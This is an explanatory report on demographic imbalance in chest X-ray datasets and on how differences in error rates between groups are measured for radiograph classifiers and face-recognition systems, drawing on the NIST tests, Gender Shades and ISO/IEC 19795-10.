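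ChestX-ray14 has no race labels, and CheXpert's were released separately from its images. Stanford's centre for AI in medicine released patients' self-reported race after research showed that neural networks can predict it from an X-ray, according to the page for *Stanford AIMI's CheXpert Demo Data*. Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) used these labels for 112,105 frontal images in *From Detection to Mitigation*. Of these images, 78.2% were of White patients, 14.7% of Asian patients and 7.1% of Black patients. The researchers left out patients in an "Other" category, which they considered too small to analyse, so each group's share of the whole collection is somewhat lower.

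Shannon evenness, which is 1 when all groups are the same size, is 0.98 for sex in this sample and 0.60 for the three racial groups. It is less informative about age because it measures how unequal the age bands are but not which ones are large. With the five bands above, evenness is 0.77 for ChestX-ray14 and 0.81 for CheXpert, although the patients in one collection are much older than those in the other.

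The share of images with a given disease label also varies by race. In Mottez and colleagues' sample, 18.3% of Black patients' images are labeled as showing an enlarged heart, compared with 11.5% of White patients' and 12.9% of Asian patients'. As a result, Black patients have 11% of the images with this label, though they have 7% of all images. The rate for fluid around the lungs is lowest among Black patients, who have 6% of the images with that label. Men and women have nearly the same rates of the four conditions studied, while patients aged 70 or over have higher rates of all four than younger patients.

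The imbalance is greater in a part of CheXpert's test set that eight radiologists read. Of the 327 patients Mottez and colleagues list by race, 276 are White, 51 are Asian and none are Black. They compared how often the radiologists disagreed about patients in different groups and concluded that labelling errors were probably not a major cause of differences in model accuracy, but their data provide no evidence on whether this is true for Black patients.

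Test sets for commercial products have a similar racial mix in the studies that reported race. Walston and colleagues calculated typical shares for these studies of 64.8% White, 14.0% Asian, 9.8% Black, 6.8% Hispanic and 4.5% other patients. Only 8% of the studies reported race, so the mix in the other test sets could be quite different.

The collections are also imbalanced by location. Three of the four main collections each come from a single American institution, and the fourth comes from a hospital in Spain. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* reports that nearly all population-level imaging datasets come from high-income settings. A collection from a hospital in such a setting could have equal numbers of men and women but few patients with diseases that are common elsewhere.

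### A growing archive compared with two populations

The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a US archive that three professional societies help to lead, began as a resource for AI research on COVID-19. Unlike the collections above, it keeps growing. Hospitals began contributing images in August 2021, and by April 2023 the public part covered over 55,000 patients from nine sites. A sampling program assigns about 80% of patients to the public part and holds back the rest, keeping the demographic mix of the two parts similar.

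Whitney and colleagues measured the make-up of the public part after each new batch. They counted each patient once, with the age and other details recorded at the patient's first appearance, which was usually a COVID-19 test. They then calculated the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical group shares, for three pairs of populations:

- all patients in the archive and the 2020 US census
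- the archive's COVID-19 patients and the national case counts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)
- the CDC case counts and the census, as a benchmark for the other two.

For age, the first two distances stayed fairly constant and close to each other. For race, they became almost equal in August 2022. For sex, the archive's patients as a whole matched the census better than its COVID-19 patients matched the CDC counts, and this difference grew slightly as the archive's share of men rose. The patients as a whole also had the closer match for race and ethnicity combined, and a much closer one for ethnicity alone (Hispanic or non-Hispanic).

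Although the archive's racial makeup was almost equally distant from the census and the CDC counts, its share of Black patients was substantially larger than in either. This made the archive less representative by both standards, but it also gave researchers more images for measuring errors for Black patients.

Whitney and colleagues used cumulative counts, so new batches could change these distances less and less as the archive grew. Adding 1,000 patients can change a group's share by up to 17 percentage points in an archive of 5,000, but by less than two in an archive of 55,000. Late in the study, a distance could therefore stay stable even if a new batch had a very different mix.

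Missing data also affected the comparison, because race was unknown for about 10% of the archive's patients and over 30% of the CDC cases. If unknown race is counted as its own category, this difference alone produces a distance of about 0.22, even if the patients with known race have the same mix in both sources. The many CDC cases with no recorded ethnicity probably explain much of the poor match on ethnicity. The CDC data also include probable cases and can count a person again after a second infection, whereas the archive includes only confirmed cases and counts each patient once.

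*RSNA's MIDRC Chest Radiographs for COVID (Lin 2024 subset)*, a data card from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a selection of X-rays from patients whose age, sex and race are all on record, so researchers can use every image to compare groups. But if hospitals record race less often for some groups, the selection excludes a larger share of those groups' patients.

### Which population a hospital test should match

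The MIDRC study used two reference populations, residents and people with a disease. A third possible reference population, patients who have a chest X-ray, can differ from both. Suppose that in one town people aged 60 or over are 25% of residents, 50% of patients who have chest X-rays and 65% of patients with pneumonia. A test set in which half the patients are 60 or over would match only the X-rayed patients.

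For a classifier that will read every chest X-ray in a hospital, the patients X-rayed there are usually the right group to compare the dataset with. Their demographic mix determines how many false alarms the staff see and how often the classifier is correct overall.

The share of pneumonia cases that the classifier misses depends instead on the ages of the patients with pneumonia. If it misses 10% of cases in people under 60 and 20% in older people, it misses 16.5% of the cases in the town. Weighting the two rates by the ages of all residents would give 12.5%, and weighting them by the ages of the X-rayed patients would give 15%. The test set also needs enough patients with pneumonia in each age group to estimate the two rates.

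Residents are a better reference than hospital patients for a screening programme that invites everyone, or for finding out who never gets an X-ray, because a hospital's records include only the people who reach it. Whitney and colleagues cite evidence that the use of medical imaging differed between demographic groups during the pandemic. If one group makes up 10% of the people with pneumonia in a town but only 5% of those who get an X-ray, a test set that perfectly matches the hospital's patients will also underrepresent that group.

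The right reference population also depends on where a model is used. *Physics World's AI algorithms in radiology* notes that a dataset from an Asian country will not represent the population of a Nordic one. A developer who wants to sell the same product in both places needs to compare the test data with each population. Reference populations can also change over time. Whitney and colleagues planned to use hospital admissions for later COVID-19 comparisons because the CDC was changing how it reported cases.

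### How much age and sex explain differences in disease labels

Disease labels can be more common in one collection than in another because its patients are older. In CheXpert, 40% of the images are labeled with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), compared with 12% in ChestX-ray14. Effusions are more common in older patients, and CheXpert's patients are older than ChestX-ray14's.

Badawy and colleagues tried to remove this effect with direct standardisation, a method from epidemiology. They divided both collections into ten groups by age and sex and calculated how common each label was in each CheXpert group. They then averaged these rates, weighting each group by its share of ChestX-ray14:

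standardised prevalence = Σ (group's share of ChestX-ray14 × prevalence in that CheXpert group)

The result estimates how common a label would be in CheXpert if its patients had the same ages and sexes as those in ChestX-ray14. Badawy and colleagues report that standardisation removed about 25% to 40% of the difference between the collections, depending on the label. However, their paper contains two conflicting sets of standardised figures. One is in the main results, and the other accompanies the confidence intervals (all in percent):

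| Label | ChestX-ray14 | CheXpert | Standardised, main results | Standardised, with confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 4.16 | 6.12 | 5.66 | 5.69 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 10.31 | 15.16 | 13.21 | 15.52 |
| Pleural effusion | 11.88 | 39.98 | 31.07 | 39.18 |
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 2.05 | 23.75 | 16.91 | 23.05 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 2.48 | 11.93 | 9.08 | 11.09 |

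The claim of 25% to 40% depends on the main results. With the other figures, standardisation removes 22% of the difference for consolidation, 9% for cardiomegaly and 3% for effusion and oedema. For atelectasis, it makes the difference slightly larger. The confidence intervals are too narrow to explain the conflict. For effusion, the interval runs from 39.04% to 39.32%, far above the 31.07% in the main results.

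The rates that Mottez and colleagues found in CheXpert allow a rough check of how much of the difference in prevalence age explains. In their sample, effusion appears in 37.4% of images of patients under 70 and 43.7% of images of older patients. About 24% of ChestX-ray14 images show people aged 60 or over, so perhaps a tenth show people aged 70 or over. Reweighting the CheXpert rates to that age mix lowers the prevalence of effusion from 39.7% to 38.0%, which removes about 6% of the difference. The same calculation for cardiomegaly removes about 14%. Narrower age bands would probably remove more, so the check does not show which figures are right. It supports the general finding that age explains part of the difference, but not the specific range of 25% to 40%.

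Children make up 4.7% of the images in ChestX-ray14, but CheXpert has only three images of girls and none of boys, so standardisation cannot estimate a rate for boys in CheXpert. If a spreadsheet treats the missing rate as zero, the standardised figure is too low, though only by about one percentage point for effusion.

Most of the difference remains in either version. For effusion, even the larger reduction leaves a gap of 19 percentage points. Badawy and colleagues suggest that CheXpert may include more hospital inpatients and more X-rays from portable machines, and that the two collections' labelling programs may use different rules. They cannot separate these causes with their data. They treated CheXpert's uncertain labels as negative, so counting some of them as positive would widen the gap.

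### The STANDING Together recommendations

The international project STANDING Together has tried to make such comparisons easier by specifying what the makers of health datasets should document. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project reached its 29 recommendations. Clinicians, data scientists, patients and others voted on drafts in three online rounds, with 194 people in the first, and the researchers revised the text between rounds. At a final meeting, 26 participants discussed each item and kept those with at least 70% of the vote.

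Eighteen recommendations are for the people who make datasets. Several would give an auditor information that is missing from many radiograph collections:

- which groups are in the dataset, why the makers chose those categories, and which groups they know to be missing
- whether patients reported their own attributes, and how many entries are "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say"
- whether some groups have more missing data than others
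- how the makers selected the data, and which earlier datasets they reused.

The last item would have revealed the children's X-rays in the COVID-19 datasets. The recommendations also say that if details such as ethnicity could identify or endanger a patient, the dataset's makers should publish totals instead of a label for each person.

The other 11 recommendations are for people who use the data. Developers should identify in advance which groups a product might harm or serve less well. Their data should appropriately represent the product's intended population, and they should report any group with too few patients. By this standard, a hospital classifier's data should be compared with the patients whose X-rays it will read, not with the census.

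The recommendations are voluntary unless a funder or regulator requires them. The one on representation sets no minimum number of patients, and no single number would suit every disease or product. One way to choose a number is the calculation by Walston and colleagues, which starts from the smallest gap a tester wants to detect. Detecting a ten-point difference in sensitivity, like the one in their tuberculosis example, takes about 140 diseased patients in each group. If a group makes up 7% of the patients and 2% of its members have the disease, an unselected test set would need about 100,000 patients to include 140 diseased patients from that group.

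## How differences in error rates between groups are calculated

Testers have to choose which error rate to compare between groups, and how to express the gap, before they can decide how many people to test. For face recognition, the usual rates are the false match rate (FMR) and the false non-match rate (FNMR). FMR is the share of comparisons between photos of two different people that a system wrongly accepts, and FNMR is the share of comparisons between two photos of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Both depend on the threshold for declaring a match.

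### One threshold or one for each group

An airport gate normally applies the same threshold to every traveller. This can give groups very different false match rates, even if their scores differ only slightly. Suppose the cosine similarities between photos of different people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10 in two groups. The average is 0 in group A and 0.05 in group B, whose embeddings are closer together. In both groups, two photos of the same person have an average similarity of 0.70, also with a standard deviation of 0.10.

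| | FMR, group A | FMR, group B | FNMR, group A | FNMR, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.40 for everyone | 3.2 per 100,000 | 23 per 100,000 | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| 0.40 for A and 0.45 for B | 3.2 per 100,000 | 3.2 per 100,000 | 0.13% | 0.62% |

With a shared threshold, strangers in group B are seven times as likely to match as strangers in group A. Group B's score curve is shifted by only half a standard deviation, but false matches come from the far end of the curve, where a small shift changes the rate a lot. The ratio also depends on the threshold, so ratios from tests with different thresholds are not comparable. At a threshold of 0.20, for example, the rates are 2.3% for group A and 6.7% for group B, a ratio of about three.

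In the second row, the groups have equal false match rates. The same difference between them now appears as a gap in FNMR, with group B's members rejected almost five times as often. This comparison helps in studying how well a network separates the faces in each group. The shared threshold shows what people would experience at the gate, but a tester who used it and reported only FNMR would find no gap.

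Using a different threshold for each group at a real gate would require knowing each traveller's group, and an impostor might gain by claiming to be in the group with the lower threshold. The international standard for such tests, discussed below, uses the term "differential treatment" for acting differently on people because of their group.

### NIST's summary measures

With more than two groups, testers need a way to summarise the error rates. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page of results for face-recognition algorithms, uses several summary measures. For false matches, it compares pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, which makes 50 groups (two sexes, five age groups and five regions). These results use one threshold per algorithm, which gives an overall FMR of 3 per 100,000. The false non-match results use a stricter threshold, with an overall FMR of 1 per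 100,000, and compare only regions of birth.

The table applies the measures to two hypothetical systems with four groups each. The false match rates are per 100,000 comparisons.

| Measure | System X: 1, 3, 9, 27 | System Y: 1, 27, 27, 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst rate / best rate | 27 | 27 |
| Worst rate / arithmetic mean | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Worst rate / geometric mean | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| Mean absolute log ratio | 0.48 | 0.54 |
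| Gini coefficient | 0.70 | 0.32 |

Dividing the highest group error rate by the lowest gives the ratio that is easiest to explain, but it ignores every group in between. Dividing the highest rate by the arithmetic mean of all the groups' rates includes every group, but the highest rate also raises the mean, so the ratio can never exceed the number of groups.

One measure divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, which is the nth root of the product of n rates. For system X, the geometric mean is the fourth root of 1 × 3 × 9 × 27, or 5.2, and the ratio is 27 / 5.2, which is also 5.2. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that NIST's 2022 draft on summary measures treated this ratio as the leading candidate. The ratio is sensitive to very low rates. If the false match rate of system X's best group fell from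 1 per 100,000 to 0.01 per 100,000, the ratio would rise from 5.2 to 16, even though no group's rate had increased. If that group had no false matches, the geometric mean would be zero and the ratio undefined.

The mean absolute log ratio measures how far a typical group is from the geometric mean, GM:

mean absolute log ratio = (1/n) Σ |log₁₀(FMR / GM)|

A value of 0.48 means a factor of 10^0.48, or about three, in either direction.

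The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, averages the differences between all pairs of groups. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, use a version with a correction for small numbers of groups:

G = ( n / (n − 1) ) × Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n² x̄)

Here x is a group's error rate, x̄ is the average rate, and the double sum counts each pair twice. For system X, G is 4/3 × 168/320 = 0.70. G is 0 when all rates are equal and 1 when one group has all the errors. NIST's web page describes the coefficient as the mean absolute difference divided by the mean, instead of the usual twice the mean. Taken literally, this description would give system X at least 1.05, above the maximum for a Gini coefficient.

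System Y has the same FMR as system X in two groups and a higher one in the other two. Y is still more equal than X by three of the five measures, because three of its four groups share the highest rate. It is less equal only by the log ratio. Publishing only a Gini coefficient would make the system with more false matches look better, so testers need to report each group's rate alongside any summary measure.

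Merging groups can also change the result. If each of system X's groups has the same number of comparisons, combining the groups with the lowest and highest error rates gives a rate of 14, and combining the other two gives 6. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.70 to 0.40 even though the system has not changed. Howard and colleagues therefore recommend that testers report how they defined the groups and how large each one is.

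NIST also publishes ratios of error rates between specific groups, such as people born in East Africa and people born in Eastern Europe. For each region, it calculates the geometric mean of the error rates across ten combinations of age and sex, then divides one region's mean by the other's. This prevents a difference in age or sex between the two samples from looking like a difference between regions.

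### Combining false matches and false non-matches

A buyer choosing between systems may want one number that covers both kinds of error. In *Fairness in Biometrics*, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2020) proposed the fairness discrepancy rate, which subtracts the largest gaps between any two groups from 1:

fairness discrepancy rate = 1 − [ α × (largest gap in FMR) + (1 − α) × (largest gap in FNMR) ]

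The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the importance of false matches relative to false non-matches. Scientists at NIST proposed the inequity rate, which multiplies ratios instead:

inequity rate = (highest FMR / lowest FMR)^α × (highest FNMR / lowest FNMR)^(1 − α)

Howard and colleagues then proposed the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE):

GARBE = α × G(FMR) + (1 − α) × G(FNMR)

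A higher fairness discrepancy rate means smaller gaps between groups, while higher values of the other two measures mean larger gaps. *A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics* (2024) applies such measures to programs that recognise speakers by voice.

Suppose system X has FNMRs of 1%, 1%, 2% and 3% in its four groups. The table gives each measure with α = 0.5, and again after an imaginary repair that makes the FMR 10 per 100,000 in every group:

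| Measure | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness discrepancy rate | 0.98987 | 0.99000 |
| Inequity rate | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| GARBE | 0.52 | 0.17 |

The repair removes a 27-fold gap in false matches, but the fairness discrepancy rate changes by only 0.00013. The largest gap in false match rate was 0.00026, while the largest gap in false non-match rate was 0.02, about 77 times as large. The two gaps would count equally only if α, the weight on the false match gap, were 0.987.

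Howard and colleagues found the same problem in real error rates. They copied by hand the results NIST published in 2019 for 126 algorithms and eight demographic groups. With α = 0.5, over 95% of the fairness discrepancy rates were between 0.9 and 1. False matches accounted for half of the typical score only once α reached 0.99. A buyer who set α to 0.5, expecting both errors to count equally, would in practice be comparing only false non-matches.

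The inequity rate's values were spread more widely over its scale, from 2.4 to 26.4 at α = 0.5. But it has no upper limit, and it is undefined if any group has no errors. GARBE ranged from 0.165 to 0.618 and can handle a group with no errors. Howard and colleagues prefer it based on three criteria: ease of interpretation, a clear reference point and the ability to handle zeros. They did not test whether the measure penalises the gaps that harm people most, and GARBE, like the Gini coefficient it is based on, gives system Y the better score.

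None of these measures includes overall accuracy. A system that rejects everyone has equal error rates in every group. Howard and colleagues therefore plotted GARBE against overall FNMR and kept the nine of 126 algorithms that no other algorithm beat on both. Choosing among those nine still requires deciding how much extra overall error to accept for a smaller gap between groups.

Newer work by the testing company Fime and academic partners also examines disagreement between measures. *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* compares 19 measures in varied real-world conditions and concludes that the right one depends on the type of bias a tester is looking for. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) applies this to certification and concludes that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias. A certificate based on one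 score would be risky because, as Systems X and Y show, a developer could improve the score by making some groups' error rates worse.

### What ISO/IEC 19795-10 asks for

The standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 (ISO, 2024) covers tests of how biometric systems perform for different demographic groups. According to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), it specifies that testers should report differences and ratios between groups in the false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate (FNMR), but it does not prescribe a single score.

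For two groups, the standard includes both a difference and a ratio. If the FMR is 1% in one group and 3% in the other, the difference is two percentage points and the ratio is three. For more than two groups, it includes the Gini coefficient and the worst rate divided by the geometric mean of the groups' rates. Measures that combine FMR and FNMR appear only in an informative (non-binding) annex. *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates* (Vemury and Howard, 2022) had already described these combined measures as deprecated in a draft, and noted that the drafters had not settled how to handle error rates of zero.

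The standard also covers how to choose a threshold, calculate uncertainty, plan the sample size, and report who was tested and the threshold policy. It includes failures that happen before any comparison, such as when a camera cannot capture a usable image of someone's face. If a system fails to enrol the people it would have rejected, its FNMRs could be equal across groups for that reason alone. The standard does not explain how to find the cause of a gap, and it does not apply to programs that estimate age or gender. ISO marked it for revision in 2025.

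### Measures for chest radiograph classifiers

Testers compare a chest X-ray classifier's results between groups in four main ways:

| Gap in | What the tester calculates for each group | Needs a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | probability that a random diseased case scores above a random healthy one | no |
| True positive rate (sensitivity) | share of patients with a disease whom the classifier flags for it | yes |
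| Underdiagnosis rate | share of patients with disease whom the classifier labels as having no finding | yes |
| Calibration | how closely predicted risks match the observed frequency of disease | no |

The gap is the difference between two groups' error rates, or between the highest and lowest rates if there are more than two groups. Underdiagnosis counts only the missed cases that a classifier labels as having no finding. Of 100 patients with pneumonia, a classifier might flag 80 for pneumonia, flag 12 only for some other condition and label eight as having no finding. It has missed 20 cases of pneumonia, but its underdiagnosis rate is 8%. The 12 patients flagged for another condition may still get a doctor's attention, while the eight could be sent home.

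To measure calibration, a tester sorts patients into bands by predicted risk and compares the average prediction in each band with the share of patients who have the disease:

calibration error = Σ (band's share of the group) × |average predicted risk − observed frequency|

### How prevalence affects the measures

Differences in prevalence, the share of a group's images that are labeled with a disease, can create gaps in some of these measures even if the disease looks the same in every group. Suppose each patient has one image, and the disease leaves a strong sign, a weak sign or no sign on that image. Its prevalence is 20% in group A and 5% in group B.

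| Sign on the image | Share of diseased patients | Share of healthy patients | Risk of disease in A | Risk of disease in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | 5% | 71% | 34% |
| Weak | 30% | 15% | 33% | 10% |
| None | 20% | 80% | 6% | 1% |

A classifier that learned these risks exactly would be perfectly calibrated in both groups. It would have to use group membership, which neural networks can partly infer from an X-ray. If a hospital flags every patient with a risk above 30%, it flags patients with strong or weak signs in group A but only those with strong signs in group B. The true positive rate is 80% in A and 50% in B, a gap of 30 percentage points. The false positive rate is also higher in A, at 20% compared with 5%.

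The gap in true positive rate between groups changes with the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the classifier would find half the cases in group A and none in group B. At 9%, it would find 80% in both. Readers can therefore learn little from a published gap unless the tester also reports the threshold and explains why a hospital would choose it.

If a classifier ignores group membership and trains on equal numbers of patients from A and B, it learns an average risk for each sign: 59% for strong, 22% for weak and 3% for none. With the 30% threshold, it flags only strong signs and finds 50% of the cases in each group. This removes the gap in true positive rate but makes the risk estimates wrong for both groups. A patient with a weak sign gets an estimate of 22%, when the true risk is 33% in group A and 10% in group B. Of the patients it flags, 71% in A are actual cases, compared with only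 34% in B.

The classifier's average prediction is 14.6% for group A, where 20% have the disease, and 10.4% for group B, where 5% do. It underestimates risk in group A and overestimates it in group B, but the calibration error is 5.4 percentage points in both. Comparing only the size of the errors would miss this difference, so testers need to report their direction as well.

When prevalence differs between groups, an imperfect classifier generally cannot be well calibrated for each group and also have equal true and false positive rates across groups. Testers have to decide which matters more for the intended use. Equal true positive rates are a reasonable priority if the main harm is missed disease. Calibration matters more if doctors use the predicted risk itself, for example to decide whether a patient needs a CT scan.

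### When AUC hides a gap

In the example, AUC is 0.83 in both groups for both classifiers. AUC depends only on the order of the scores within a group, and both classifiers rank strong signs above weak ones and weak signs above none. A tester who compared only AUC would report no gap for the classifier that misses 20% of cases in group A and 50% in group B.

The same happens whenever one group's scores are all lower, whether the reason is prevalence, a different scanner or a flaw in the model. Comparing scores across groups can reveal the shift. With the calibrated classifier, a random diseased patient from A scores above a random healthy patient from B 94.5% of the time, but the figure is only 71.5% when the diseased patient is from B and the healthy patient is from A.

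A gap in AUC can also be misleading because it can appear even when the classifier reads each type of image equally well in every group. If the healthy patients in one group have more scars or other old damage, as is likely with older patients, they are harder to tell apart from diseased patients, and AUC will be lower for that group.

### How much error rates vary by chance

A group's measured error rate depends partly on which patients happen to be in the test set. For a sensitivity s measured on n diseased patients, the usual 95% margin of error is

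margin = 1.96 × √( s(1 − s) / n )

At a sensitivity of 80%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way with 60 diseased patients and 2 points with 1,500. Adding healthy patients to the test set doesn't reduce the margin, because sensitivity is calculated only from diseased patients.

The uncertainty in the gap between two groups' error rates includes the uncertainty in both rates. If one group has 60 diseased patients and a margin of error of 10.1 points, and the other has 1,500 and a margin of 2.0 points, the margin for the gap is √(10.1² + 2.0²), or 10.3 points. Nearly all of it comes from the smaller group, so adding patients from the larger group would barely reduce it.

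The formula fails when errors are very rare, as false matches are. If a tester observes no false matches in 100,000 independent comparisons, the formula gives a margin of zero, but the true FMR could be as high as about 3 per 100,000. The upper 95% confidence limit after n comparisons without an error is roughly 3/n.

Face comparisons are not independent, because the same photo appears in many pairs. The 50 million pairs of different people in each group of RFW, a balanced test set, contain far less information than 50 million pairs with no photos in common would. Testers often estimate uncertainty with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data at random, with replacement, and recalculates the result for each. In *Assessing Performance and Fairness Metrics in Face Recognition*, Conti and Clémençon show that the ordinary bootstrap needs a correction called recentring to be valid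 for error rates averaged over pairs of images.

*Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates* (Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that resamples people instead of comparisons, so that all of one person's attempts stay together. The method records the largest change in any group's error rate in each new sample and uses these changes to set one margin for all the groups. In a test on 13,160 people from a collection of mugshots, the overall false non-match rate was 2.96% and the margin was 0.94 percentage points. The rates for women (5.66%) and White people (5.30%) exceeded the overall rate by more than the margin, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

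### Why the worst group looks worse as groups multiply

Schuckers and colleagues use the largest change because a tester who looks for the worst of many groups will usually find one that seems bad. Suppose a classifier's true sensitivity is 80% in every group, and each group has 60 diseased patients. By chance alone, a tester would typically find these results:

| Number of groups | Lowest measured sensitivity | Gap between highest and lowest | Chance that at least one group's 95% interval misses the true value |
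|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 6 points | 10% |
| 10 | 72% | 16 points | 40% |
| 50 | 68% | 23 points | 92% |

With 50 groups, the classifier's lowest measured sensitivity is 12 percentage points below the true value, even though its true sensitivity is the same for every group. A study of 50 groups will therefore tend to report a larger worst-group gap than a study of two groups, even if both test the same classifier.

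Dividing a fixed number of people into more groups also makes each group smaller. Schuckers and colleagues simulated 400 people with ten attempts each and a true FNMR of 2.5% in every group. The margin that contained the largest chance deviation in 95% of simulations was 1.8 percentage points with three groups and 3.0 with six. Halving a group's size widens its margin by about 41%, but this margin grew by 71%, so smaller groups alone do not explain the increase.

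Ratios were much less stable. The corresponding margin was a factor of 2.7 with three groups and 290 with six, because some simulated groups had almost no errors. With 1,200 people, the factor was 1.6 for three groups and 2.5 for six. Reporting only a worst-to-best ratio from a small test could therefore make a fair system look extremely unequal.

One way to test whether chance could explain a worst-group gap is to shuffle the group labels among the patients with the disease and recalculate the gap, thousands of times. Shuffling removes any real link between group and error but keeps the number and size of the groups. If only 5% of the shuffled datasets have a gap as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Chance could easily produce a gap of 16 points among ten groups of 60 patients, but the same gap between two groups of 1,500 would be very strong evidence of a real difference.

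## Tests of finished face-recognition systems

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (2018), the best-known test of unequal errors on faces, tested online services that label a face as male or female, not face-recognition systems. Buolamwini and Gebru also counted the skin tones in two existing benchmarks and built their own. The online services did much worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. According to Parker's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, a 2020 paper for the Security Industry Association, the most quoted figure from this line of work is that two of the services mislabelled nearly 35% of the photos of Black women.

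Comparing a dataset's demographic counts with a system's error rates suggests that underrepresentation causes errors, but doesn't establish it, because the skin tones in a benchmark can't be used to determine what a company trained its service on. Grother and colleagues mention another possible cause, that some photos of dark-skinned people in the test were underexposed. IBM, whose service was among those that made these errors, released a better version and reported that skin type alone had very little effect on its gender labels. This could mean that other features that vary between groups matter more, though IBM had an interest in the result.

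### NIST's 2019 evaluation

At NIST, the US standards institute, Grother and colleagues tested 189 face-recognition algorithms from 99 developers on photos of 8.49 million people. The photos came from four US government collections: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. The first three mostly follow photographic standards, but the border photos often don't because officers take them quickly.

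All four collections record age and sex. Only the mugshots record race, so for the others the researchers used country of birth, limited to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration. They found much larger gaps in false matches than in false non-matches:

| | False matches | False non-matches |
|---|---|---|
| Typical gap between groups | 10-fold to over 100-fold | under threefold |
| Region of birth | highest for West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, lowest for Eastern Europe | in border photos, higher for Africa and the Caribbean |
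| Race (mugshots) | highest for American Indians, raised for African Americans and Asians | higher for Asians and American Indians, lowest for Black people |
| Sex | 2 to 5 times higher for women | often higher for women, with many exceptions |
| Age | higher for children and the elderly | often higher for younger people, with many exceptions |

In the mugshots, Black people had more false matches than white people but the fewest false non-matches. An algorithm would produce both results if it gave higher similarity scores to all pairs of Black faces, whether or not they showed the same person. A smaller mugshot study by the Florida Institute of Technology and its partners found the same pattern. Grother and colleagues were more cautious about the false non-matches, because the time between a person's two photos may have differed by race, and ageing strongly affects whether photos match.

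The gaps usually also appeared in one-to-many searches, in which an algorithm compares a photo with a whole database. But the researchers could not detect a gap in false positives for some search algorithms, including ones from Idemia, NEC and Toshiba. NEC's algorithm was among the most accurate they had tested.

Another exception was that some algorithms developed in China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. When NIST announced the results, Grother called this an encouraging sign that "more diverse training data may produce more equitable outcomes", but stressed that the study had not looked into causes.

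### Results since 2019

NIST published a report on summary measures for such gaps in 2022 and has kept testing new algorithms. Its table of demographic results for one-to-one comparisons, as updated in March 2025, is the basis for an analysis from the Federation of American Scientists, FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The most accurate algorithm falsely matched West African women over 65 about 358 times as often as Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The rates were about one in 50 and one in 15,000. Across the ten best algorithms, the average gaps in false matches were:

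- 23-fold between West Africans and Eastern Europeans
- 4.6-fold between women and men
- 2.9-fold between people over 65 and people aged 20 to 35.

Chance is likely to inflate a ratio between the worst and best of 50 groups, and FAS warns that narrow groups give noisy estimates. But if the three average gaps simply multiplied, the ratio would still be about 300, so the 358 is not just a chance result from one small group.

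Even the group with the lowest false match rate, 1 in 15,000 (about 7 per 100,000), is above the overall rate of 3 per 100,000 at NIST's threshold. This is probably because the overall rate covers more varied pairs of people, while the group rates compare strangers of the same sex, age group and region. Grother and colleagues cite a US government study in which pairing strangers of the same age, sex and race raised false matches about a hundredfold over random pairing. A vendor who quotes a rate for random pairs is therefore describing a much easier test.

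The photos may account for some of the gap between countries. FAS notes that cameras and lighting differ, and that some countries' records may contain more mislabelled photos. If a photo is filed under the wrong name, a correct match can be counted as a false one. Parker gives an example from the 2019 results, in which one of the most accurate algorithms had a false match rate of about 1% for people born in Somalia but 0.07% for people born in neighbouring Ethiopia. A fourteenfold difference between two similar populations more likely comes from the records than from the faces. The chief scientist of one face-recognition company told FAS that the company sees racial gaps of only about 1.5-fold in practice, but no published test supports that figure.

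NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes a test of one-to-many searches with a database of about 350,000 people in eight groups. It gives examples of false positive rates that are about 200 times as high for East Asian women, and 19 times as high for West African women, as for Eastern European women. In another example, no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women.

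These ratios depend heavily on who is in the database:

| Group of women | People in the database | False positives, relative to Eastern Europe | Same, adjusted for group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe | 27,994 | 1 | 1 |
| East Asia | 94,115 | 200 | about 60 |
| West Africa | 10,675 | 19 | about 50 |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes false positives come mainly from the searched person's own group and that each extra person adds the same risk. Under these assumptions, most of the difference between 200 and 19 comes from the number of people of each group in the database, and the algorithms distinguish between people about equally well within each group. Adding many people from one group to a database can therefore raise that group's false positive rate, while adding them to a training set should lower it.

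NIST updated its one-to-one results again in September 2026. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the ranking of algorithms changed but the gaps between demographic groups remained.

### Causes of the two kinds of gap

NIST explains the two errors differently, and attributes false non-matches mainly to the quality of the photo. A camera may under-expose dark skin or over-expose fair skin, and if it isn't adjusted for a very tall or short person, it photographs the face at an angle. The 2019 results fit this account. People born in Africa had more false non-matches in the hurried border photos, while Black people had the fewest in mugshots, which police take with lighting meant to suit all skin tones.

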